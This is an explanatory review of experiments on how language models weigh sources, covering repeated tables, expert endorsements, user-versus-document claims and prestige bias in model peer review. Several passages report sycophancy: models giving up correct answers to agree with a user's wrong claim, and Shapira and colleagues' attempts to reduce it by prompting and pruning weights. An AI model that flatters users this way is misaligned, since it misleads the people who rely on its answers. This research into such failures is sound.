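An institution's advantage can disappear when the opposing claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues tested this with the highest- and lowest-ranked kinds of source: a government agency gave one value, and social media users gave another. They varied how many users supported the second value and how many times the users' table appeared.

| Support for the users' claim | Average change in source preference | Side that the models took |
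|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.90 points | The users, in all 13 models |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.04 points | The user, in at least 12 models |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 points | The agency |

The change is measured from the same contest without the extra user or the extra copy.

Suppose the agency is right 80 percent of the time and each user 70 percent, and the two dates start out equally likely. With one user against the agency, a careful reader should give the agency's date a probability of about 63 percent. If a second user independently supports the other date, that should fall to about 42 percent, whether the two users share a table or have one each. If the same user's table appears twice, the probability should stay at 63 percent.

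The models switched to the side whose table appeared twice, even if no new person supported it. They mostly ignored a second supporter if the table appeared only once. Repeating a table that had no source was usually enough to make the models prefer it to one that had a source.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This moved answers back toward the agency, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

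They then tried further training on Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of the model so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table matched the original model's answers to the same prompts without the repetition. The training examples included only newspapers and persons, while the tests used agencies and social media users. Combined with an instruction to assess credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition in the contest between agencies and social media users from 33.2 points to 7.2. In the contest between agencies and unattributed tables, the effect fell by 79.2 percent, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for agencies. (The abstract of a preprint version gives 99.8 and 88.8 percent as its headline figures.)

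This method makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, whether or not those preferences were justified. If the original model gave too much weight to agencies' claims, the new one would too. In this case, the preference for agencies over social media users grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

Later work suggests that the number of different sources can matter as well as the number of copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, where no source disputes the claim, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6 percent of false claims about invented people after one report. It accepted 71 percent when three outlets carried the identical report, but none when all three copies came from the same outlet. Yet in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a model of the same name and size favored the value from a single user whose table appeared twice. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the experiments differ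 in many ways. For example, the model judges a news report true or false in the first, while the second measures the probabilities of two values in a table.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to exact copies. Its acceptance rose from 64 to 76 percent with three identical reports, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted every false claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on medical evidence, cites a similar result from the GroupQA experiment, in which paraphrases of one document could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

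Repetition could easily distort a study that uses real search results to compare trust in institutions and persons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 percent of them, often because both outlets had printed the same agency story. A model is probably more likely to see several copies of an official announcement than of a named person's remark. If the model then accepted the announcement, an experimenter might mistake the effect of repetition for trust in the institution.

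### What else differs between a registry and Matthew Chen

The main experiment avoids that problem because each source has exactly one table. It shows that most of these models favour an institution's bare name over a person's. But the names also suggest different levels of access to the facts, which alone could produce the preference.

A civil registry records births, so anyone who sees two birth dates for Sarah Kim has good reason to choose the registry's. The prompt doesn't explain how Chen would know when she was born. The researchers had the agencies' names written to suit each type of entity, but no person in the main comparison has a matching role, such as registrar or family doctor. Competence therefore varies with the kind of source.

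The newspapers offer a partial check, because their names don't depend on the type of entity. At least 11 of the 13 models still preferred newspapers to persons, even though a local paper has no special access to a woman's eye colour. A match between source and subject therefore can't explain the whole ranking, but newspapers also have a general reputation for checking what they print, which an unknown person lacks.

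Schuster and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone could compute the source preference separately for each attribute in the tables. Sarah Kim's table lists her date of birth and marital status, which a civil registry would normally record, but also her eye colour and political affiliation, which it probably wouldn't. If the registry's advantage comes from its records, it should be larger for birth dates than for political affiliation. An equal advantage for both would suggest that the models respond to an official-sounding name whatever the subject.

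Place names are another confound. The names of the newspapers, and of agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, include a place from the entities' fictional world, while the people have ordinary American names and no location. Most models slightly preferred a newspaper from the entity's own area to one from elsewhere, so location has some effect. It probably explains little of the ranking, but a fairer comparison would give Chen an address in Silverbine Heights.

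The experiment also doesn't test accountability, because the prompts give neither Chen nor the registry anything to lose. A test of accountability would need someone like the registrar who signed Sarah Kim's entry and could lose her job if it were false. We can't infer from Chen's poor results how the models would treat that registrar.

We also can't tell from the results whether the models trusted the registry too much, because the prompts give no information about how often either source has been right.

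Schuster and colleagues expect their ranking to hold in realistic situations generally, but say it could change with the topic, the style of the message and the expertise of the source. They cite the 1951 experiment in which Oppenheimer was more credible than *Pravda*. They deliberately made both values equally plausible, so their results can't show how much an agency's name would help a claim that sounded wrong. All the prompts were in English, with American names for people and American naming patterns for newspapers, and the researchers think the ranking might differ in other languages.

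They also decline to recommend the ranking. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution, and that people from marginalised groups sometimes give a more credible account of what happened to them than the official one. A model that consistently ranked government agencies first would get those cases wrong.

### Whether newer models would do the same

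All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. They answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison between institutions and people on newer models.

The ranking may not carry over to much larger models, because model size affected which source was preferred in one of the study's side experiments. Schuster and colleagues labelled one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant". The smaller models tended to choose the assistant's value and the larger ones the user's, except in the Gemma family, where every model chose the user's.

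Source preferences in general don't seem to be fading. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences among real websites than older models did. Because those preferences are between websites, they could grow without any change in how a model treats people. Shapira and colleagues found that recent commercial models follow credible outside sources far more than the user's opinion, but the sources in those prompts didn't contradict each other.

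More capable models may also make better use of details about a source in a prompt. In one condition of *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a table showed that three identical reports all came from the same wire story, but the models were not told what to conclude from that. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1 percent of the false claims with the table, compared with 76 percent without it. The table barely affected phi4, which accepted 88 percent with it and 90 percent without. A model that uses such details might trust Matthew Chen much more if told that he was the registrar and had signed the entry.

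## Experiments in which one source endorses an answer

When a registry and Matthew Chen disagree about Sarah Kim's date of birth, the model has no knowledge of its own about the date, so even a slight preference for registries can determine its answer. Another kind of experiment uses questions that the model can already answer and tests whether a single source can change that answer. The experimenter adds one sentence in which a source endorses one of the options. For example, a question about the main gas in Earth's atmosphere might include the sentence "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is oxygen." The experimenter then measures how often the model answers oxygen.

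Suppose a model that normally answers nitrogen switches to oxygen in 40 of 100 trials when a professor endorses oxygen. Some of those switches might have happened whoever endorsed it. If a friend's endorsement produces 30 switches, the professor's standing accounts for only the other 10. Measuring the effect of the source therefore requires comparing different sources that endorse the same option.

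### Six kinds of source

Shapira and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all much newer than the models in Schuster and colleagues' contests. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions in many subjects. In the main test, the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the source always endorsed a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored highest.

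| Source | Example of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| User | "I believe the answer is D." |
| Acquaintance | "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was D." |
| Expert | "A domain expert says the answer is D." |
| Reference work | "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as D." |
| Several sources | "Two independent subject experts agree that the answer is D." |
| Lookup tool | The model calls a piece of software, which returns D. |

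All six kinds of source led models to give up some correct answers. Credible outside sources had this effect far more often than the user did, and the lookup tool was especially influential. A user's report that a tool had returned D swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. Most of the tool's influence therefore seems to come from the idea that someone looked the answer up, rather than from the technical channel that delivered it.

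The user had more influence than an acquaintance. This might be because models give users special treatment, or because the acquaintance's claim reaches the model second-hand. Hearsay also had less influence on models in Jhang's experiments.

Models differed widely in how readily they changed their answers. In a later test, the model had initially answered half the questions incorrectly, and for those the source endorsed the correct option. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent.

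A model that accepted every correction and rejected every error would adopt half of these answers. If the two halves of the test count equally, Sonnet 5, which adopted 98 percent, must have adopted at least 96 percent of the wrong answers that credible sources endorsed. Opus 5, which adopted 27 percent, can have accepted at most 54 percent of those sources' corrections. A test that used only false claims from users would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5, and would not show the errors that Opus 5 failed to correct.

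These rates also make it hard to compare institutions with individuals. If Sonnet 5 accepts nearly everything from any credible source, its acceptance rates for an agency and an expert will both be close to 100 percent, even if it gives the agency's claims more weight. To detect a difference, an experimenter would need cases the model is less likely to accept, such as less plausible answers or sources with weaker credentials.

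Shapira and colleagues also had the user and an outside source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt. They tested each pair of answers in both arrangements, so that neither the user nor the source benefited from having the more plausible one. When models changed their answer, they adopted the more credible source's answer more often than the user's, often by a large margin. This result excludes trials in which a model kept its own answer, so the margin can be large even for a model that rarely changes its answer.

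### Stated reliability

In another version of the experiment, the prompt described "an independent source" that had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Models adopted the source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose.

How far the models should have moved toward the endorsed answer depends on the number of options, and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. Guessing among ten options is right 10 percent of the time, so even a source that is right 20 percent of the time provides slight evidence for its answer. If a source that errs is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the endorsed option against any other by 2.25 when the source is right 20 percent of the time, by 9 at 50 percent and by 81 at 90 percent.

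A model might give its own answer a probability of 90 percent and the endorsed option 5 percent, a lead of 18 to 1. After an endorsement from the 20 percent source, its own answer should still lead by 8 to 1. The 50 percent source should cut the lead to 2 to 1, and only the 90 percent source should make the model switch. Adoption should therefore increase with stated reliability, but a model that often follows the 20 percent source on questions it knows well is giving that source too much weight. The upward trend alone shows that models use the reliability figures, but not whether they use them correctly.

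This result is useful for comparing institutions with individuals because, if models ignored such figures, an experimenter couldn't make an agency and a person equally reliable by saying so in the prompt. However, Shapira and colleagues gave percentages only for the unspecified "independent source". They didn't test whether a professor and a textbook with the same record would have the same influence.

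### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

If models agree with users to please them, an experiment in which the individual's claim comes from the user and the institution's comes from a document will not separate flattery from trust in individuals.

Shapira and colleagues argue that flattery explains little of what they observed, because the same false claims also persuade models when an outside source makes them. In their private-grader test, models followed a user's claim about as often when the user couldn't see the reply as when they could. They propose that a sycophantic answer to a factual question usually results from the same process as a useful correction. In their view, the model revises its answer based on the prompt in both cases, but in the sycophantic case it gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claim.

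If so, a remedy for sycophancy should also make models less willing to accept corrections from good sources. The researchers tested this with two system prompts, one of which asked the model to check the user's claims before agreeing. Neither prompt mentioned other sources. Agreement with users and acceptance of credible sources both fell, and the two declines were closely correlated. The correlation was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for two open-weight models, where the researchers also tried altering the model's internal activity.

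### Disabling 1,000 weights

The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism inside the two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model has billions of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The researchers used a method called pruning, which sets a few of these weights to zero.

To choose which ones, the researchers collected 512 replies in which a model had given in to a user. In some cases the user had suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user had only doubted the right one. For each weight w they then estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero:

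pruning score = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, averaged over the replies

Here ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a reply a lower probability, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. A high score means that removing the weight should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers used a second set of 512 examples, made up of ordinary questions and instructions, to identify weights that the model needs for other tasks, and left those unchanged. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one weight in ten million. None of the examples included an outside source.

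On new questions with the same kinds of pressure from the user, Llama gave in 57.4 percent of the time before pruning and 37.5 percent after. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size to zero instead had no effect on the rate. Performance on other tasks mostly held up, although Qwen's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67.9 to 64.3 percent.

Pruning also weakened the influence of outside sources, which the researchers measured as the shift in log-odds toward whatever the claim supported. The table gives the percentage by which pruning reduced that shift, calculated from the researchers' averages.

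| Claim in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 35% | 42% |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 40% | 36% |
| User asserts the correct answer | 50% | 30% |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 53% | 25% |
| User doubts a correct answer | 11% | 39% |
| Reliable source doubts a correct answer | 13% | 41% |

In each model, users and reliable sources lost similar shares of their influence, even though the researchers had chosen the weights using only users' claims. This would be hard to explain if the weights served only to please the user.

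Some of the pruned weights, though, may make the model more likely to choose whichever option the prompt has just endorsed, regardless of who endorsed it, rather than help it judge claims. In Llama, pruning greatly reduced the effect of asserting an answer but barely reduced the effect of doubting one. Qwen does not show the same contrast.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The original set contained 30 percent of the resulting weights in Qwen and 39 percent in Llama. Selections based on factual questions without claims overlapped with the original set by only about 1 percent. When the researchers repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, the two sets shared 70 percent of their weights in Qwen and 85 percent in Llama. Accepting a user's claim and accepting a reliable source's claim therefore seem to depend on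 partly overlapping sets of weights.

The experiment treated experts, reference works, tools and other reliable sources as one group. Someone could use the same method to select one set of weights for claims by institutions and another for claims by individuals, then check whether the two sets overlap less than sets selected repeatedly for the same kind of source.

### Four levels of expertise

A professor and a friend differ in many ways besides expertise. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's rank in smaller steps. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on algebra problems, law exams and two sets of medical questions. For medicine, the endorser was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief medical resident or a board-certified physician. The other subjects had similar rankings, such as one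 from high schooler to professor. Each endorser simply "thinks the answer is" a given option, with no argument or technical language.

The researchers found that endorsements from higher-ranked sources generally had more influence. Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the medical test MedQA. It answered 54.3 percent of the questions correctly without an endorsement, 92.4 percent when a physician endorsed the correct answer, and 18.7 percent when a physician endorsed a wrong one. The model's answers also became more confident on average after a wrong endorsement.

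Mammen and colleagues describe the gain from a correct endorsement by a first-year student, the lowest rank, as near zero. But their table shows that the model scored 12.7 points lower with that endorsement than with no help.

### Accuracy that rises after a wrong endorsement

Some models also became more accurate after someone endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7 percent on MedQA without an endorsement, about what guessing among four options would yield. The model's accuracy rose by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen-2.5-14B improved on the algebra problems when people of each of the four ranks endorsed wrong answers, and it gained 11.4 points when the endorser was a professor.

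Such gains suggest that accuracy without an endorsement sometimes understates how well a model can answer the questions. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the prompt, instead of letting the models write an answer. A model that would normally begin with a sentence or some reasoning may give the four letters similar probabilities at that point. An endorsement of B, for example, might make it clearer that a letter should come next, so accuracy could rise whether the endorsement was right or wrong. One of the printed algebra questions also has a fifth option, E, which this method would have left out.

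Comparing correct endorsements with wrong ones avoids this problem, because both prompts contain the extra line. The next table shows a model's accuracy after a correct endorsement minus its accuracy after a wrong one by the same kind of person, in percentage points. The figures come from the MedQA results of Mammen and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy without endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
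|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 54.3% | −10.8 | −1.6 | 20.9 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | −10.7 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3% | −11.9 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | −7.7 | −3.8 | −0.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25.7% | 8.9 | 27.3 | 39.1 | 91.0 |

The ranking by expertise still holds. In all five models, the difference grows at every step, so poor baselines can't explain the ranking. But the lowest rank should be interpreted differently. Four of the five models did better after a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than after one endorsed a correct answer, so they tended to move away from whatever the student chose. Perhaps their training data contained many exercises in which a student's answer is the mistake to find.

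Naming a source can therefore make a model less likely to accept a claim. If a model accepts a claim more often from an agency than from a first-year student, part of that gap could come from the student lowering acceptance. The same could be true of individuals with other roles.

The largest increase usually comes at the last step, from chief resident to physician. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference jumps from about zero to 67 points. A chief resident is already a doctor and should do well on exam questions, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to justify such a jump. The physician is also certified by a professional board, which is an institution, and could lose that certification. We can't tell whether the models responded to the certification, to the seniority or just to the familiar phrase "board-certified physician".

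Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible to experts as other models. Their method doesn't really test this, because if the experimenter reads the answer before the model has written anything, a reasoning model has had no chance to reason about whether the physician is wrong.

### Subtracting an expert's style

Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of experts by changing a model's internal activity while it answers, which researchers call steering. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers wrote correct answers to the same questions in the style of a professor and in the style of a high schooler, without saying who was speaking. They then averaged the activations for each style and subtracted:

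steering vector = average activation (professor style) − average activation (high-school style)

Finally, they subtracted this vector from the activations of models answering medical questions after a physician had endorsed a wrong answer. Accuracy moved back toward its level without an endorsement. The researchers report that adding the vector made endorsers with low credibility more persuasive.

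A vector made from writing style changes the effect of a job title, even though the endorsements contain no expert prose. The models may represent formal writing and expert status in similar ways. If they do, an agency's press release could gain influence from its official tone as well as from the agency's name. An experiment that gave the agency formal prose and the individual casual prose would then mix the effect of tone with the effect of the source.

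The researchers take the result as evidence that models represent authority internally, but the two styles differ in more than authority. One of the casual answers explains gene editing as "kinda like" using find-and-replace in a document, so the vector could also represent formality, precision or confidence. Subtracting it might also make the model less responsive to correct endorsements, but the published comparison covers only wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that loss, since their remedies for sycophancy also made models accept fewer good corrections.

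### Users against documents

Two studies compare claims by users with claims in documents, rather than individuals with institutions, and reach opposite conclusions. In the older one, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models two versions of a passage that supported different answers to a question. They put one version in the user's query and the other among documents supposedly retrieved by a search system, and also tested the reverse arrangement. In the most extreme cases, wrong information from the user misled a model about three times as often as wrong information from the documents.

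The researchers distinguish this from sycophancy because the user wants a factual answer and expresses no preference. They attribute it to excessive trust in the user's authority as a human. But in their illustration of the prompt, the user's passage comes directly before the question, and the retrieved passages come after it. The models could have treated the user's passage as part of the question, or given it more weight because it was next to the question.

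*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on everyday-knowledge and arithmetic questions. Prompts included short, templated assertions from a user ("The answer is bank, I assume"), from documents ("The answer is bank, documents say"), or from both. For each source, the researchers estimated how much a correct assertion multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, the factor was 7.9 for a user and 10.5 for documents. Documents had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, although the average difference was modest.

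In this study, the assertion closest to the question had more influence. On the everyday questions, moving the user's assertion from second place to first cut its median share of the total influence from 29.1 to 19.9 percent. Position is therefore a plausible explanation for the older result. The older study also used earlier models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and developers may have trained later ones to rely more on documents.

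There is some direct evidence of such a change during training. Li, Li and colleagues compared the original Llama models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85, which means the preference shifted from users to documents. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. A similar comparison could show whether a preference for institutions also arises late in training, but this one covers only users and unspecified documents.

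The wording of the assertions probably contributes too. "I assume" and "I reckon" express doubt, while "documents indicate" doesn't. The researchers also ran a version with fuller sentences, in which a claim about revolving doors in banks, for example, is introduced by either "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings". With those sentences, users and documents had almost equal influence. The researchers think that natural, relevant wording distracts from the attribution. Alternatively, the user's claim may have gained support because some of the new phrases for users, such as "I've observed", describe first-hand experience.

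Most of the 27 models accepted right and wrong assertions alike. After further training on a mixture of helpful and misleading assertions, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer in the face of a wrong assertion 67 percent of the time, up from 18 percent. When its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct assertion 65 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. So the model became less willing to change its answer in general, as in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, but also better at telling good information from bad. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the model may do less well on unfamiliar material.

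### Unnamed experts and textbooks

None of these experiments includes an accountable individual. The professor, the domain expert and the physician are unnamed roles, and the prompts include no consequences for being wrong. The user is a particular person, but the prompts include no information about them except that they hold an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues describe their authoritative references as institutional or published sources, but the examples are a textbook, a peer-reviewed reference, an encyclopedia entry and a university reference guide. Only the guide clearly represents an institution, and the prompt doesn't name the university. The experiment includes no agencies or newspapers. A textbook usually has named authors with reputations to protect, so it is arguably closer to an accountable individual than the anonymous professor is.

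Even a clear difference in effect between the experts and the references would be hard to attribute to the kind of source. The encyclopedia entry is "carefully fact-checked" and another reference is "peer-reviewed", while the professor "teaches this subject". A model might respond more strongly to the references because someone has checked them, and it might respond just as strongly to a professor whose answer two colleagues had checked.

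## Experiments that change only the name attached to a text

A professor in an endorsement experiment is unnamed, but researchers can also use names that the model knows. They attribute the same text to different authors, universities or news outlets, and ask a model to rate it or to choose between versions. If an essay averages 4.0 points under one name and 4.3 under another, the second name raises the rating by 0.3 points relative to the first.

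These experiments mostly measure how models rate a text's quality, so they are indirect evidence about whether models accept its claims. A model could rate a paper higher because its author works at Harvard without becoming more likely to repeat the paper's findings as fact.

The effect of a name also depends on whether the model judges items one at a time or chooses between them. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who receives requests for papers, data or a CV. When one person asked, the models approved every request, whatever the person's country. When two people asked and only one could succeed, the models clearly preferred some regions over others. These people were requesters, not sources, but a byline could similarly decide which of two identical texts a model chooses, even if it doesn't change the model's decision about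 either text alone.

### Outlets, journals and the form of a name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how 12 models from six developers respond to the names of real news outlets, scientific journals and conferences, and online shops. In the news test, a model saw two stories with the same meaning, each under a different outlet's name, and was asked to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories and calculated the share of pairings that each outlet won. If names had no influence, every outlet would win about half.

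Larger models generally had stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources in a similar order.

The effect of a name depended on the topic. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) in 96 percent of its comparisons in health and medicine but only 19 percent in computer vision. Since 19 percent is far below half, the journal's name must have counted against the computer vision papers. Models chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97 percent of its comparisons for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. The topic mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover every subject.

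Ranking specialist venues higher is mostly sensible, because a medical journal's reviewers may know little about computer vision. But for papers in computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

These results make it more likely that the civil registry had an advantage over Matthew Chen partly because its name fit the question.

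The form of a name also affects the model's preference. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of contests when the prompt used its name, but in only 53 percent when the prompt used its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51 percent when it used the address of its X page. The researchers ranked handles against other handles, so a general distrust of social media can't explain the drop. The model probably didn't connect the handle with the organisation and treated it as an average source. An experiment that gives an agency's full name but identifies a person by a handle would therefore partly measure whether the model recognises the source.

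Khan and colleagues also replaced names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. Follower counts had mixed effects, and some models preferred sources with fewer followers. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all 13 models tended to side with the account that had more. Khan and colleagues' models also reacted differently to "K years old" and "established in year Y" as descriptions of an outlet's age, although the two phrases give the same information.

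### Telling a model to ignore the source

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and chose one. The articles differed in content and style, so the researchers compared the choices when the outlets' names were hidden, shown and swapped.

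Showing the names changed the choices substantially. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would choose a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. The smaller models chose more evenly. Much of the preference was for the outlet's name, so counting only which outlets a model recommended could wrongly suggest that it preferred left-leaning arguments. But the swaps don't show that politics caused the preference, because real outlets also differ in size, age and reputation for accuracy.

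In another condition, the researchers told the models not to favour any news source. This had little effect, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew.

The models can follow other instructions about how to choose. In a test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent of the time when the researchers told it to prioritise price. An instruction about price identifies the number the model should use. An instruction to ignore a name is harder to follow, perhaps because the model would have to work out what it would have chosen without seeing the name.

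An operator who wants the source to have no influence can delete the name before the model reads the text. This works when the text contains everything the model needs, but it works poorly for a claim about cracked bridge cables, where the source may be the only evidence the model has.

### Unknown authors at real universities

Peer review suits this question because a manuscript usually lists both an author and an institution. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, removed the real authors, and attributed each article to 40 invented people at four real universities. Harvard and Stanford were the prestigious ones, and the other two were Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, which are public universities in the same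 states.

GPT-4o mini assessed each manuscript first as a journal editor and then as a specialist reviewer, scoring it from 1 to 100 in each role. As editor, it also decided whether to reject the manuscript without review, and as reviewer, it wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. The researchers paired every name with every university and article and repeated each combination 50 times. The experiment produced 402,500 responses, including those for the anonymous copies.

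A model may already recognize a text whose byline is changed. GPT-4o mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers from their original titles and abstracts, so a false byline would have contradicted an attribution it had already learned. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts and kept checking until the model could no longer identify anyone.

Naming a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent, or at most one point on the 100-point scale. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, which was barely statistically significant. The effect on the editor's score was more robust and appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences.

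The invented people's names had less influence. The gender or race a name suggested changed the scores by 0.3 percent or less on average, but the effect depended partly on the university next to the name. The gap between the reviewer's rejection rates for women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

Whether a manuscript had a name and university on it made more difference than which university it was. The model recommended rejecting manuscripts with a name and university 1.7 percentage points less often than anonymous copies. The name and university always appeared together, so we can't tell whether the model was responding to the person or to the institution. Separating the two effects would require some copies with only a name and others with only a university.

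Adding an author made almost no difference to how often the model, acting as editor, rejected articles without review. It rejected 10 percent of anonymous copies and 9.97 percent of those with an author. The experiment used ten articles, so the model may have rejected the same one almost every time and sent the other nine to review. Names might have more influence on borderline manuscripts.

### Small effects that win most comparisons

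Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found an effect that looks much larger. They had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities.

They measured this preference in two ways. One was the whole-number rating that the model wrote. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B rated a paper higher under the stronger university in 4.3 percent of comparisons, lower in 1.5 percent, and the same in the rest. The other was an average over all the ratings that the model could have given, weighted by their probabilities:

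soft rating = sum of (each rating × its probability)

By this measure, the stronger university won 68.6 percent of comparisons and the weaker one 26.6 percent. The researchers suggest that the developers' later training hides a bias that the model still has.

Rounding could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives a rating of 6 a probability of 0.70 and a rating of 7 a probability of 0.30, for a soft rating of 6.30. If a better-known university changes the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, the soft rating is 6.31. The model writes 6 in both cases, but the better-known university wins the comparison. A win rate of 68.6 percent therefore shows that the preference is fairly consistent but doesn't measure its size.

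The effect on acceptance decisions shows more clearly how much this matters in practice. QwQ-32B moved 21.4 percent of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author was listed at a stronger university, and 17.5 percent when the author was at a weaker one.

Information about a person can affect ratings more often than the person's university does. When GPT-4o mini reviewed accepted papers, it rated an author with 100 publications in leading venues higher than one with none in more than 40 percent of comparisons. It rated a stronger university higher than a weaker one in 15.3 percent. However, the difference in publications was extreme and stated in the prompt, whereas the model had to rely on its own knowledge of which universities rank highly.

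A university's name could be weak evidence about things that a manuscript's text doesn't reveal, such as whether the data are genuine or the code works. Howell and colleagues argue that a preference for prestigious universities must be bias in such experiments, because the manuscript is the same and the university can't provide any further information about it. But the model is given only one copy at a time, so it has no way to establish that the manuscripts are the same. Whether a penalty of 1 percent is too large depends on how well the name predicts hidden problems with the data or code, which nobody measured in this experiment.

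They have better evidence that some of these associations are wrong. When they asked a related model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors, it gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, but tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. This suggests that a model can be confidently mistaken about what an affiliation implies, though it doesn't tell us how good a paper from either kind of university is likely to be.

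### Famous economists and elite universities

Experiments with unknown authors can't measure the effect of a personal reputation. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) used the names of real economists, so it comes closest to comparing people and institutions that a model has heard of. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o mini rated 30 papers under combinations of 10 affiliation conditions and 30 author names, which included leading economists, lower-ranked economists and invented people. Prominent names and elite universities each raised the ratings by about 2 to 3 percent compared with anonymous copies.

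A later version covers four models and 330 papers, and varies names and universities separately. For example, one copy might have only a famous economist's name and another only a university. The models acted as reviewers for a leading journal and rated each copy from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table gives the average difference in rating from an anonymous copy, calculated from the researchers' estimates. The less prominent universities are Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Chulalongkorn in Thailand.

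| Model | Ten leading economists | Ten unknown names | MIT, Harvard and LSE | Three less prominent universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.37 | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.21 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.03 |

In three of the four models, a famous person's name raised the rating more than an elite university's name did. Schuster and colleagues found the opposite with invented sources, which have no fame. A sufficiently prominent person can therefore reverse the preference for institutions over individuals.

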